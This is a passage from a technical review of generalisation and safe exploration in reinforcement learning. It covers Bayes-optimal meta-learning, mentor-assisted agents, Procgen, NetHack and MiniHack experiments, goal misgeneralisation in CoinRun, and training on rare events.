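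The same holds at the bridges. In the rounds where the stone broke the left bridge, crossing the right one always earned 10 points. A network that remembers whether the left bridge broke can earn those points, so training on total reward favours throwing the stone and then acting on the result.

The agent's behavior depends on its training objective. Ortega and colleagues also describe training a network to copy an expert who knows which world it is in. The result is Thompson sampling, in which the agent in effect picks a world at random according to its belief and does what the expert would do there. In the bridge example, the expert never tests the bridges, so the copy crosses one at random and averages −45.

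In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps, and the networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents. The networks' internal states also largely matched the Bayes-optimal agents' statistics, though the networks seemed to store unnecessary information, such as the order of coin tosses when only the counts matter.

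This is good evidence for the mechanism in small problems. But an agent can pull any lever in a bandit again after a bad result, so the tasks included nothing like a collapsing bridge. Mikulik and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training finding it, which may not happen in complex worlds.

In-context learning in language models may work similarly. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes it as this kind of Bayesian prediction, carried out by the network's activations alone. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that, for a mixture of several task types, uncertainty about which type the model is facing shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in its input.

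### When the true world was not in training

A meta-trained agent's prior is its training distribution. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) states that the theory's predictions therefore carry over to a new world only if that world could have come up in training. Bayes' rule multiplies a world's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

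Suppose exactly one of the two bridges was bad in every training world, but in the agent's current world both are bad. The agent throws the stone at the left bridge, which collapses. The test raises its belief that the right bridge is safe to 100%, so it crosses and dies, for a total of −101. It would have done better by refusing to cross.

Even rare exceptions in training could have prevented this. Suppose both bridges are bad in a fraction ε of training worlds. After the left one collapses, the right one is safe with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Testing it with a second stone is worthwhile if that probability is below 99%, which happens once ε exceeds about 0.5%, or one training world in 200. The best policy then tests the second bridge as well. A designer who wants cautious agents can therefore add unpleasant worlds to the training distribution, but has to think of them first. Ortega and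 colleagues leave open how to design training tasks so that agents cope with worlds outside the distribution. They also note that maximising an average ignores how widely the results vary, and suggest training more often on worlds where the agent does badly to produce more cautious policies.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* bounds the extra error from a shift in the inputs by an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions, so a small shift does limited harm. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) reports a test on a version of Tiger, a classic problem where a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen for an unreliable clue before opening one. The clues were right 70% of the time in training and 80% in the test. A standard meta-trained network averaged −25.56,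 while a network with an added prediction module averaged −15.94, which was close to the best possible. Both networks had trained on the same worlds, so how an agent represents its belief also affects how well it handles a change.

### How much training generalisation can require

So far the best policy has been easy to find. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* how many actions an algorithm must take in total during training to find a policy that works across many worlds. Each episode has H steps, with A possible actions at each step, and a total reward between 0 and 1.

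If rewards and transition probabilities differ between worlds by much less than 1/H, the problem is trivial, because small differences cannot add up to much over H steps and a policy that is good in one world is good in all. At differences of about 1/H it can become hopeless. They construct a family of worlds with the same states and the same deterministic transitions, in which only the rewards differ slightly. Each world is easy to solve by itself, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Any algorithm still needs on the order of

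$$\min\{A^H,\; 2^d\}$$

trials to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average reward is within 1/4 of the best, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. (The comparison is with the best policy of a simple, linear kind.) With two actions, 100 steps and at least 100 features, that is about 10³⁰ trials. The reason is that each world has good paths that are easy to find, while the path that is good in every world is one among A^H, and the rewards give no hint of where it is.

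Meta-learning does not avoid the bound. In these worlds, an agent can solve a new world substantially faster than from scratch only if it has already trained for an exponential number of trials.

Malik and colleagues also found that the problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. If the worlds also share deterministic transitions, and the algorithm can estimate the reward still available from any state, it can build the policy one step at a time by choosing the action that does best on average over a sample of worlds. For 100 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 9 million sampled worlds per step, which is large but far below 10³⁰.

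The lower bound is a worst case for worlds built to be difficult, and it does not show that any real game is like that. The positive result is just as far from practice, because procedurally generated levels usually differ in their layout and therefore in their transitions. Still, the contrast between the two conditions is informative. A memorised route is useful only from its starting point, whereas habits like attacking strange monsters from a distance are useful almost anywhere and are easier to find by averaging over many worlds.

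### Without the test stone

Without the stone, the agent's best choice is to refuse to cross unless it is more than 90.9% sure that one of the bridges is safe. Memory no longer helps, because the agent can learn which bridge is bad only by crossing one, which is fatal half the time. By refusing, it gives up the 10 points that an informed agent would collect.

Refusing looks less attractive if the agent will pass the same bridges many times in one life, because once it has survived a bridge it can keep using it safely. For N crossings, the expected return from gambling is ½ × 10N − ½ × 100 = 5N − 50, which is positive when N is above 10. An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore accept a 50% chance of death unless its designer increases the penalty for death.

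*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about such gambles. The agent has one endless life with no restarts. It is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every world that a computer program could describe, its performance will with probability 1 approach the best still possible from wherever it is. This seems a modest demand, since an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal once it does as well as anyone could there.

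Cohen and colleagues assume that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. They then show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it jumped off a cliff a hundred times and then gave up jumping for good. Some describable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the 101st jump leads to heaven, so an agent that gave up would not be optimal there. The same argument applies after any number of jumps. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance falls to zero as the attempts continue. With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to do anything that might destroy it, which they call being incapacitated.

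The theorem applies to agents that have one life and do not rule out any describable world in advance. It does not cover training in a game that restarts after each death, and it does not specify when the disaster will happen. A Bayes-optimal agent can escape the theorem by giving up on rewards it considers too unlikely. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent begins with a 50% belief that this time will never come. Trying the second action early is worthwhile, but after a failed try at step 100 the belief in "never" rises to 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The agent therefore stops exploring, and will never find out if the reward changes at step 150. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, and it seems right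 to evaluate an agent in a dangerous world on the risks it avoids as well as on what it discovers.

### Asking for help

An agent can also learn about a danger from someone who already knows it. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to gain enough information, it lets a mentor choose the action and watches. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's prior includes both the true world and the mentor's true policy. Mentee is an idealised agent that considers every describable world, which no real computer can do. The guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't limit what goes wrong earlier.

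Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a prior over worlds. At each of T steps their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that step. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. Its overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

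$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{agent's action}).$$

Here x_t is the situation at step t and μ_t is the payoff. Using a product makes the goal much stricter than in ordinary learning theory, where the average loss per step only has to approach zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps errs only 1% of the time. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the agent has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

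The agent also needs a way to apply one answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that when the agent uses the mentor's answer from a similar situation instead of the right answer, the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations. This assumption fails if the description of a situation leaves out what matters, as when an agent groups Medusa with the floating eye and applies a mentor's advice about mirrors to both.

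They prove that asking for help is not enough in general, even with local generalisation. If the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. With 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and a million steps, at least 90% of the sections never get an answer, and there the agent is wrong half the time. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of only about 1 in 40,000, if the payoffs change as fast as the proof allows with a proportionality constant of 1. Over the million steps, however, the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

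The agent can do well if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a limited ability to fit arbitrary sets of answers. Rules of the form "cross if the bridge is wider than some threshold" make up such a class. For threshold rules like these, the theorem also requires that situations not be concentrated on a few carefully chosen points. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and asks the mentor at random times to correct the weights, so that the agent makes few mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever a situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question then approach zero as T grows.

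How quickly they do so depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and one feature, these terms come to a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For ten features, they come to a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions, a much weaker guarantee. The algorithm may do better than these bounds.

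The guarantee is relative to the mentor's safety, so a less safe mentor makes it weaker. It covers avoiding catastrophe but not earning reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to worlds where actions change what happens later and some changes are permanent. In those worlds, both the total reward lost and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of steps.

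### When help is slow or absent

In the 2024 model the mentor always answers within the same step, but many dangers leave no time to wait for an answer. Suppose the agent at the bridges can ask without penalty, but each step of waiting carries a 1% risk of death. Asking is then worth about 0.5 points if the answer takes nine steps and −0.5 if it takes ten. In the second case the agent does better to walk away, provided that is safe. An agent already in the water with a kraken may have no safe action to take while it waits.

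In a turn-based game like NetHack, the monsters wait while the player thinks, so a slow answer does no harm. But an agent playing alone has nobody to ask. A written guide can serve as a mentor for hazards that someone has already described, but not for a rule that changed in the latest version.

The need for help also declines only as fast as new situations become less frequent. With the 1,000 equally rare hazards of the earlier example, an agent that asks about each new kind would still ask roughly 0.37 questions per episode after 1,000 episodes. With the long-tailed generator, it would still ask 0.18 per episode after 10,000. These late questions concern the rarest hazards, which a mentor is also least likely to have experienced.

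## Experiments: training on some levels and testing on new ones

An agent that practises on only a few levels can score well by memorising them. Researchers can use a procedural generator to measure how much of its skill carries over to new levels. They train the agent on levels generated from a fixed set of seeds, then test it on levels from other seeds without further learning. They repeat this with larger sets of seeds but the same total practice, so an agent with 10,000 levels plays each one a hundredth as often as an agent with 100.

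### How many levels close the gap

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) first trained agents on a single hand-made level of their version of Zelda. The agent has to fetch a key and leave through a door while monsters try to kill it. After 60 million steps, agents averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four hand-made levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and an agent that pressed buttons at random did better on three of them. Agents trained on a newly generated level in every episode averaged 3.56 out of 6.87 on new levels of the same difficulty, and 4.38 after 100 million steps.

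Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training levels. In their main game, CoinRun, the agent runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past obstacles and monsters that kill on contact. In a second game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the squares around it. Every agent practised for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

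| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With the larger of two networks, the gap in success rate between training levels and new ones fell below one percentage point at 8,000 training levels in CoinRun and at 64,000 in the mazes. The smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

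Training on more levels sometimes improved even the training score. In a harder variant with many coins, agents scored 14.0 on a training set of 100 levels, 10.4 on one of 1,600, and 16.0 when every level was new. Cobbe and colleagues think the training score improves because the generator produces some easy levels, where agents learn skills they can use on the hard ones.

A year later the same laboratory, OpenAI, extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, which is roughly how Atari games work. These agents became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth.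 Tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

In NetHack, Küttler and colleagues found that the gap between performance on training seeds and on 100 held-out seeds was already narrow at 1,000 training seeds, fewer than the number of levels CoinRun needed. NetHack isn't necessarily easier to master, though, because this result covers only the early part of the game. Even with unlimited seeds, their monk reached only dungeon level 5.4 on average when playing for score, and the game has more than 50 levels.

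As the agents got deeper into the dungeon, chameleons killed them more often. These monsters keep changing into other creatures, and Küttler and colleagues suggest that the network then receives symbols it has seen too rarely to interpret.

Later work on NetHack found overfitting in some agents that learn from recorded games. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), agents built on one type of network kept improving on new dungeons as they trained on more data, but agents that added a transformer, the type of network behind language models, did not. *Katakomba* (2023) called for more datasets that list the seeds of their games, so that researchers can compare how an agent performs in dungeons it has seen and in new ones.

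### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Procgen test in much the same form, often with 200 training levels. For example, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applied it to agents that learn from recorded play, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) applied it to agents that estimate the value of each action.

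Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with random button-pressing on the same levels. In the Procgen version of CoinRun, after 8 million steps, the agents' scores on training and new levels differed by only 0.02 points on a scale of 0 to 10. But they scored just 5.72 on new levels, failing on more than 40% of them, while random play scored 3.28.

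In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, the result was worse.

| Heist, points out of 10 | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Agents after 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| Agents after 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

The longer runs nearly quadrupled the agents' advantage over random play on the training levels, from 0.88 points to 3.40, and gained nothing measurable on new ones. (They also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length was not the only change.)

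Scores also depend on how the tester turns a policy into actions. A policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent restricted to its most likely action may repeat a failing move forever, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. That explanation would fit the theory that an unsure agent without memory does better with some randomness.

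Keshari's study covers half of the Procgen games, in easy mode, with one algorithm and little computing power, so it is weak evidence of the best that agents can do.

### Running past the coin

Training on more levels helps only if the levels vary in the feature that will change at test time. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs to the end of the level gets the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still got past monsters and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it pursues the wrong goal.

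Training on a very large number of levels does not prevent it. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent got it 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Much of this success is luck, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. According to the paper, the small advantage plausibly came only from the agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

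A little variety in the coin's position during training can prevent this failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. If an agent that runs right picks up about half of the moved coins by accident, it misses only about 1% of all coins in training, and even that was enough to change what it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

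The amount of variety needed differs between games. In a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Training sometimes doesn't determine which feature of an object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and nothing in its training had made that choice wrong. Similarly, an agent that avoids a deadly yellow monster might have learned only to avoid yellow, and tests on levels where all such monsters are yellow would not reveal this.

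### Exploring when places do not come back

An agent has to explore to find rewards or learn about dangers, and some of the best exploration methods assume that the world stays the same. One of them, *Go-Explore* (2019), returns to promising states from an archive. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), it can return either by loading a saved copy of the game or by replaying the recorded actions, which works because the same actions always have the same results.

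Go-Explore's archive of visited states and the routes it finds don't help in a new dungeon. A researcher could still run Go-Explore on one NetHack seed during training, since Küttler and colleagues forbid reloading saved games only in tests, but the search would find a good route through only that dungeon. The archive also needs a rule for which states count as the same. Go-Explore compares shrunken images of the screen, a method Küttler and colleagues expect to fail on NetHack's screens full of symbols.

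Other methods pay the agent a bonus for novelty. The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has been in state s during the whole of training:

$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

If almost every state is new, N(s) is 1 almost everywhere, so almost every state gets the same bonus and the agent has no guide to where to explore. The designer can count something coarser, such as the agent's position on the map, but those counts accumulate across maps. After 10,000 visits to the top left corner on many different maps, the bonus for going there is down to 0.01, even if the top left corner of the present map is unexplored and contains the exit.

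*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared this bonus with one that resets each episode and gives 1 for the first visit to a position and 0 after that. The test was a MiniHack task where the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls and gets a reward only at the goal. Without a bonus, agents scored close to 0. The table shows the average reward over five runs.

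| Number of different maps | Bonus counted over all training | Bonus counted within the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Endless | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Counting over all training works perfectly on one map and is useless by the time there are ten.

The within-episode bonus can also do worse than the bonus counted over all training. On a single map with many dead-end corridors, episodes were too short for the agent to try every corridor. The within-episode bonus was the same for each corridor, so the agent had no reason to try a different one in the next episode. It averaged 0.10 with this bonus and 0.96 with the bonus counted over all training.

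What the agent counts matters as much as when the count restarts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, a bonus based on counts over all training scored 0.99 on endless lava maps. A message such as "The door opens!" is a good sign on every map, while a given position is good only on some. They conclude that counting over all training works when the things counted have similar value across worlds. In NetHack, this is true of kinds of hazard but not of layouts.

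A designer often cannot tell in advance which of the two bonuses will suit a game, and Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying them was a good compromise. The product scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on all four tasks they tried. Multiplying also gave the best results on 16 MiniHack tasks, where they used more advanced bonuses that do not need hand-picked features.

The evidence from NetHack itself is mixed. Küttler and colleagues used a bonus learned over all training, based on how badly one network predicts another's output in a given state. It raised the valkyrie's success rate at finding the stairs by 16 percentage points, an even larger gain than the monk's, but lowered the wizard's by 13.

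### Exploring when several policies disagree

Two methods apply the theory that an agent on a new level should act as if it did not know which game it was in. One of them, LEEP, by Ghosh and colleagues, trains four policies together, each on its own random sample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement. Each policy is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If three policies go left with 90% probability and the fourth goes right with 90%, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas an average would go left 70% of the time.

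The sampling helps with rare situations. Each policy's sample has about a 63% chance of including any given level. If a hazard occurs on just one of the 200 levels, there is an 82% chance that some of the policies have trained on it and others have not. When the policies favour different actions in response to the hazard, the combined policy hedges between them.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games. LEEP did better on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well in BigFish. The clearest result came from Maze with only 50 training levels, where PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started with. LEEP avoided this decline. Two variants, one with four policies but no penalty and one that averaged the policies, did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

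Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that hedging at random is a poor way to explore. They trained a separate policy to see as many different views as possible within an episode, with no reward for reaching the goal. After training on 200 mazes, this policy explored new mazes almost as well as the ones it had trained on, with a gap of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for policies that sought the goal. This is probably because an agent can memorise the way to the goal in each maze, but exploring a maze thoroughly requires a habit that works in any maze, such as following the wall.

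Their method, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten reward-seeking policies. When enough of the policies agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of them agree again. The number of steps is random so that the agent does not move back and forth between two places forever.

| Score on new levels after training on 200 | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
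|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The Heist result is striking because PPO does no better there than Keshari's random play. Two hundred levels evidently contain enough information to solve most new ones, but standard training doesn't use it. The benefit depends on the game, however. In Leaper, ExpGen did slightly worse than PPO. In Zisselman and colleagues' runs on Dodgeball, all the methods scored poorly and LEEP lost its advantage over PPO.

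In Maze, a wrong turn only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that an agent should explore more carefully where a wrong action can lead to disaster, and suggest that it avoid actions its policies agree are bad. This rule would not have helped at the two bridges without a test stone, because policies that disagree about which bridge is safe do not agree that either is bad.

Both methods also depend on the policies disagreeing when they are wrong. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents made the same mistake in every training run. Ten CoinRun agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level would probably all vote to run past a coin placed elsewhere.

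### New levels from the same generator

In nearly all these tests, the same generator makes the training levels and the new ones, so the new levels are mostly new arrangements of known parts under known rules. *Imagined Autocurricula* describes the Procgen test levels as unseen levels with "the same underlying mechanics". A good score therefore gives little evidence about how an agent would handle an unknown rule.

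Agents can fail on levels in a different style even when the rules stay the same. Justesen and colleagues also tested agents on levels that people had designed. In Frogs, where the agent crosses roads and rivers, their best agents won 57% of difficult generated levels but none of the five hand-made ones. One hand-made level had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced, but the researchers could not fully explain the failures on the other four. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems, agents did about as well on hand-made levels as on generated ones.

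Average scores also hide rare hazards. Suppose a hazard appears on one level in 1,000. A training set of 200 levels has an 18% chance of including it, and a test on 100 new levels has about a 10% chance of including it. Cobbe and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents on 10,000 episodes, where the hazard would appear about ten times. Dying every time would lower an agent's average score by about 0.1 percentage points, less than the typical difference between two training runs of their best agent.

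## Experiments: changing how often rare situations appear in training

Average scores hide failures in rare situations, but a researcher who controls the environment can test those situations separately. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) built three environments where a few items are common and most are rare, then tested agents on the rare ones alone. In each environment, the probability of the x-th most common item is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all items are equally common, and a larger α makes the rare ones rarer.

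In the playroom, the agent sees three of 50 objects and reads an instruction to lift one of them. With α = 3, the most common object is 125,000 times as likely to come up in a draw as the rarest. In a harder task, with α = 2, the agent must put the named object into one of two boxes. It practises lifting all 50 objects but putting only the ten most common into boxes, so the test on rare objects also requires it to combine skills it learned separately. The gridworld has 20 fixed maps with 20 objects each, one of which is the goal. Maps and goals are both drawn with α = 2, so the rarest goal on the rarest map comes up about once in 400,000 episodes. The labyrinth is a set of 30 existing game tasks with α = 1.

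The table gives scores for IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A score of 1 means success every time in the playroom and gridworld, and human-level play in the labyrinth.

| | Same frequencies as in training | All items equally often | Rarest items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | at least 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | at least 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
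| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

An agent that lifted one of the three objects at random would score 0.33. In the labyrinth, the agent scored no worse on the rarest tasks than on the average task, perhaps because the tasks differ in difficulty. Chan and colleagues also reversed the task frequencies, so that the rare tasks became common. The agent again scored higher on its training mix (0.45) than when all tasks were weighted equally (0.31), so it did not do better on common tasks simply because they were easier.

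Another experiment compared a reinforcement learning agent with an image classifier, which is given the correct answer for every training example. Both had to determine whether a named object was on the left or the right. On rare objects, the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64. In this task, the shortage of examples of rare objects seems to have mattered more than having to learn from rewards.

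Adding a training objective that required the agent to reconstruct what it saw and read helped most consistently. It raised the score on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 in lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 in putting. In the gridworld, reconstructing images alone raised the score on rare situations from 0.24 to 0.29. Prioritised experience replay, which stores past steps and trains more often on those with surprising outcomes, raised the score for putting rare objects from 0.36 to 0.44 when used with another algorithm, R2D2. Giving the agent a transformer as its memory did not help. That memory covered only the current episode, so the agent could not use it to recall a rare object from an earlier one. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

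### When rare things come in bursts

A transformer can also handle rare things by looking them up in its recent input, without storing them in its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which training data lead it to do this. They showed a transformer eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight characters were of the same kind as the ninth, so the network could also copy their label. The test used two kinds of character that the network had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so only copying could work.

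Increasing the number of bursty sequences in the training data made the network copy more and memorise less. Raising the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. The network needed both bursty sequences and many rare kinds to learn to copy. With 12,800 kinds and α = 1, it memorised the ten most common kinds and still copied labels for new ones. It did not memorise the rare kinds at any value of α.

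Rarity without bursts does not teach a network to copy from recent examples. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained 13 types of network on similar data, and none learned to copy when no sequence was bursty. A burst also supplies several labelled examples just before the test, whereas a situation met only once has no earlier examples. These experiments are therefore evidence about few-shot adaptation rather than surviving a first encounter. Copying from recent experience could help a hero who has survived one cockatrice against another in the same dungeon, but not against the first.

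Later work has qualified the finding in several ways. Chan and colleagues could not get recurrent networks, an older type with a running memory, to learn in context at all. Lee and colleagues found that the best runs of all three recurrent types they tried did so when at least 90% of sequences were bursty, though most runs failed. *Contrast Matters* added that the examples in the input also need to differ from one another, since otherwise a model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. (*Contrast Matters* (2026) studied language tasks.)

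The ability can also disappear with longer training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the original experiments. The networks learned to copy, then gradually switched to memorised labels, even though copying would have solved every training sequence. Setting α to 1 delayed the switch, but at α = 2 the networks never learned to copy. Penalising large weights may prevent this switch.

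*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-context learning rose and declined in the same way. Networks that reused or duplicated their layers kept more of this ability than an ordinary network of the same depth, but memorised less. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that memorising was useless, all the networks reached almost 100% accuracy. A procedural generator that makes a new level for every episode also makes memorising layouts useless.

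In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) tested bursts in MiniHack and Procgen by training transformers on sequences that each contained several recordings of expert play on the same level. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on levels with six connected rooms, then tested it on a labyrinth after showing it one expert run through that labyrinth. It scored 0.78, while a transformer trained with only one recording per sequence scored −0.32.

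The network did much worse on tasks where mistakes had serious consequences. On a lava-crossing task, it neither copied the expert's actions well nor scored well. On a task with a narrow river, it mostly copied the right actions, but small mistakes left it in positions it could not recover from. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) also found that bursts raised scores on Procgen, but it found no in-context improvement there. In ordinary NetHack, no expert can demonstrate a level before the agent plays it.

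### Making a hazard common and correcting for it

A designer can also make the hazard itself more common. Importance sampling does this without distorting the averages. Take again the hazard that occurs in 0.001 of episodes and costs 1,000 points, and suppose the designer raises its frequency to 0.1. Each episode then gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its new one:

$$w_{\text{hazard}} = \frac{0.001}{0.1} = 0.01, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{0.999}{0.9} = 1.11.$$

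The weighted loss is 10 points in a tenth of episodes, so its mean is still 1. Its variance falls from 999 to 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so estimating the mean to within a tenth takes about 900 episodes instead of about 100,000. But if the designer made the hazard too common, estimates of everything else would become unreliable. If it occurred in 99.9% of episodes, for example, each ordinary episode would have a weight of 999.

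The weights matter when the agent has to decide before it knows whether the hazard is present. Without them, the agent would estimate the average loss from the hazard at 100 points per episode instead of 1, and would take a precaution that loses 50 points every episode. If the agent can see the hazard, it can learn the right response without weights, because the best way to deal with a visible kraken does not depend on how rare krakens are.

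In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) used importance sampling to reduce the variance that rare events cause in reinforcement learning. They assumed a simulator in which the designer can change the probability of a rare event, and proved that their methods for estimating a policy's value still converge. Chan and colleagues note that this work used tables of values and linear formulas, not deep networks.

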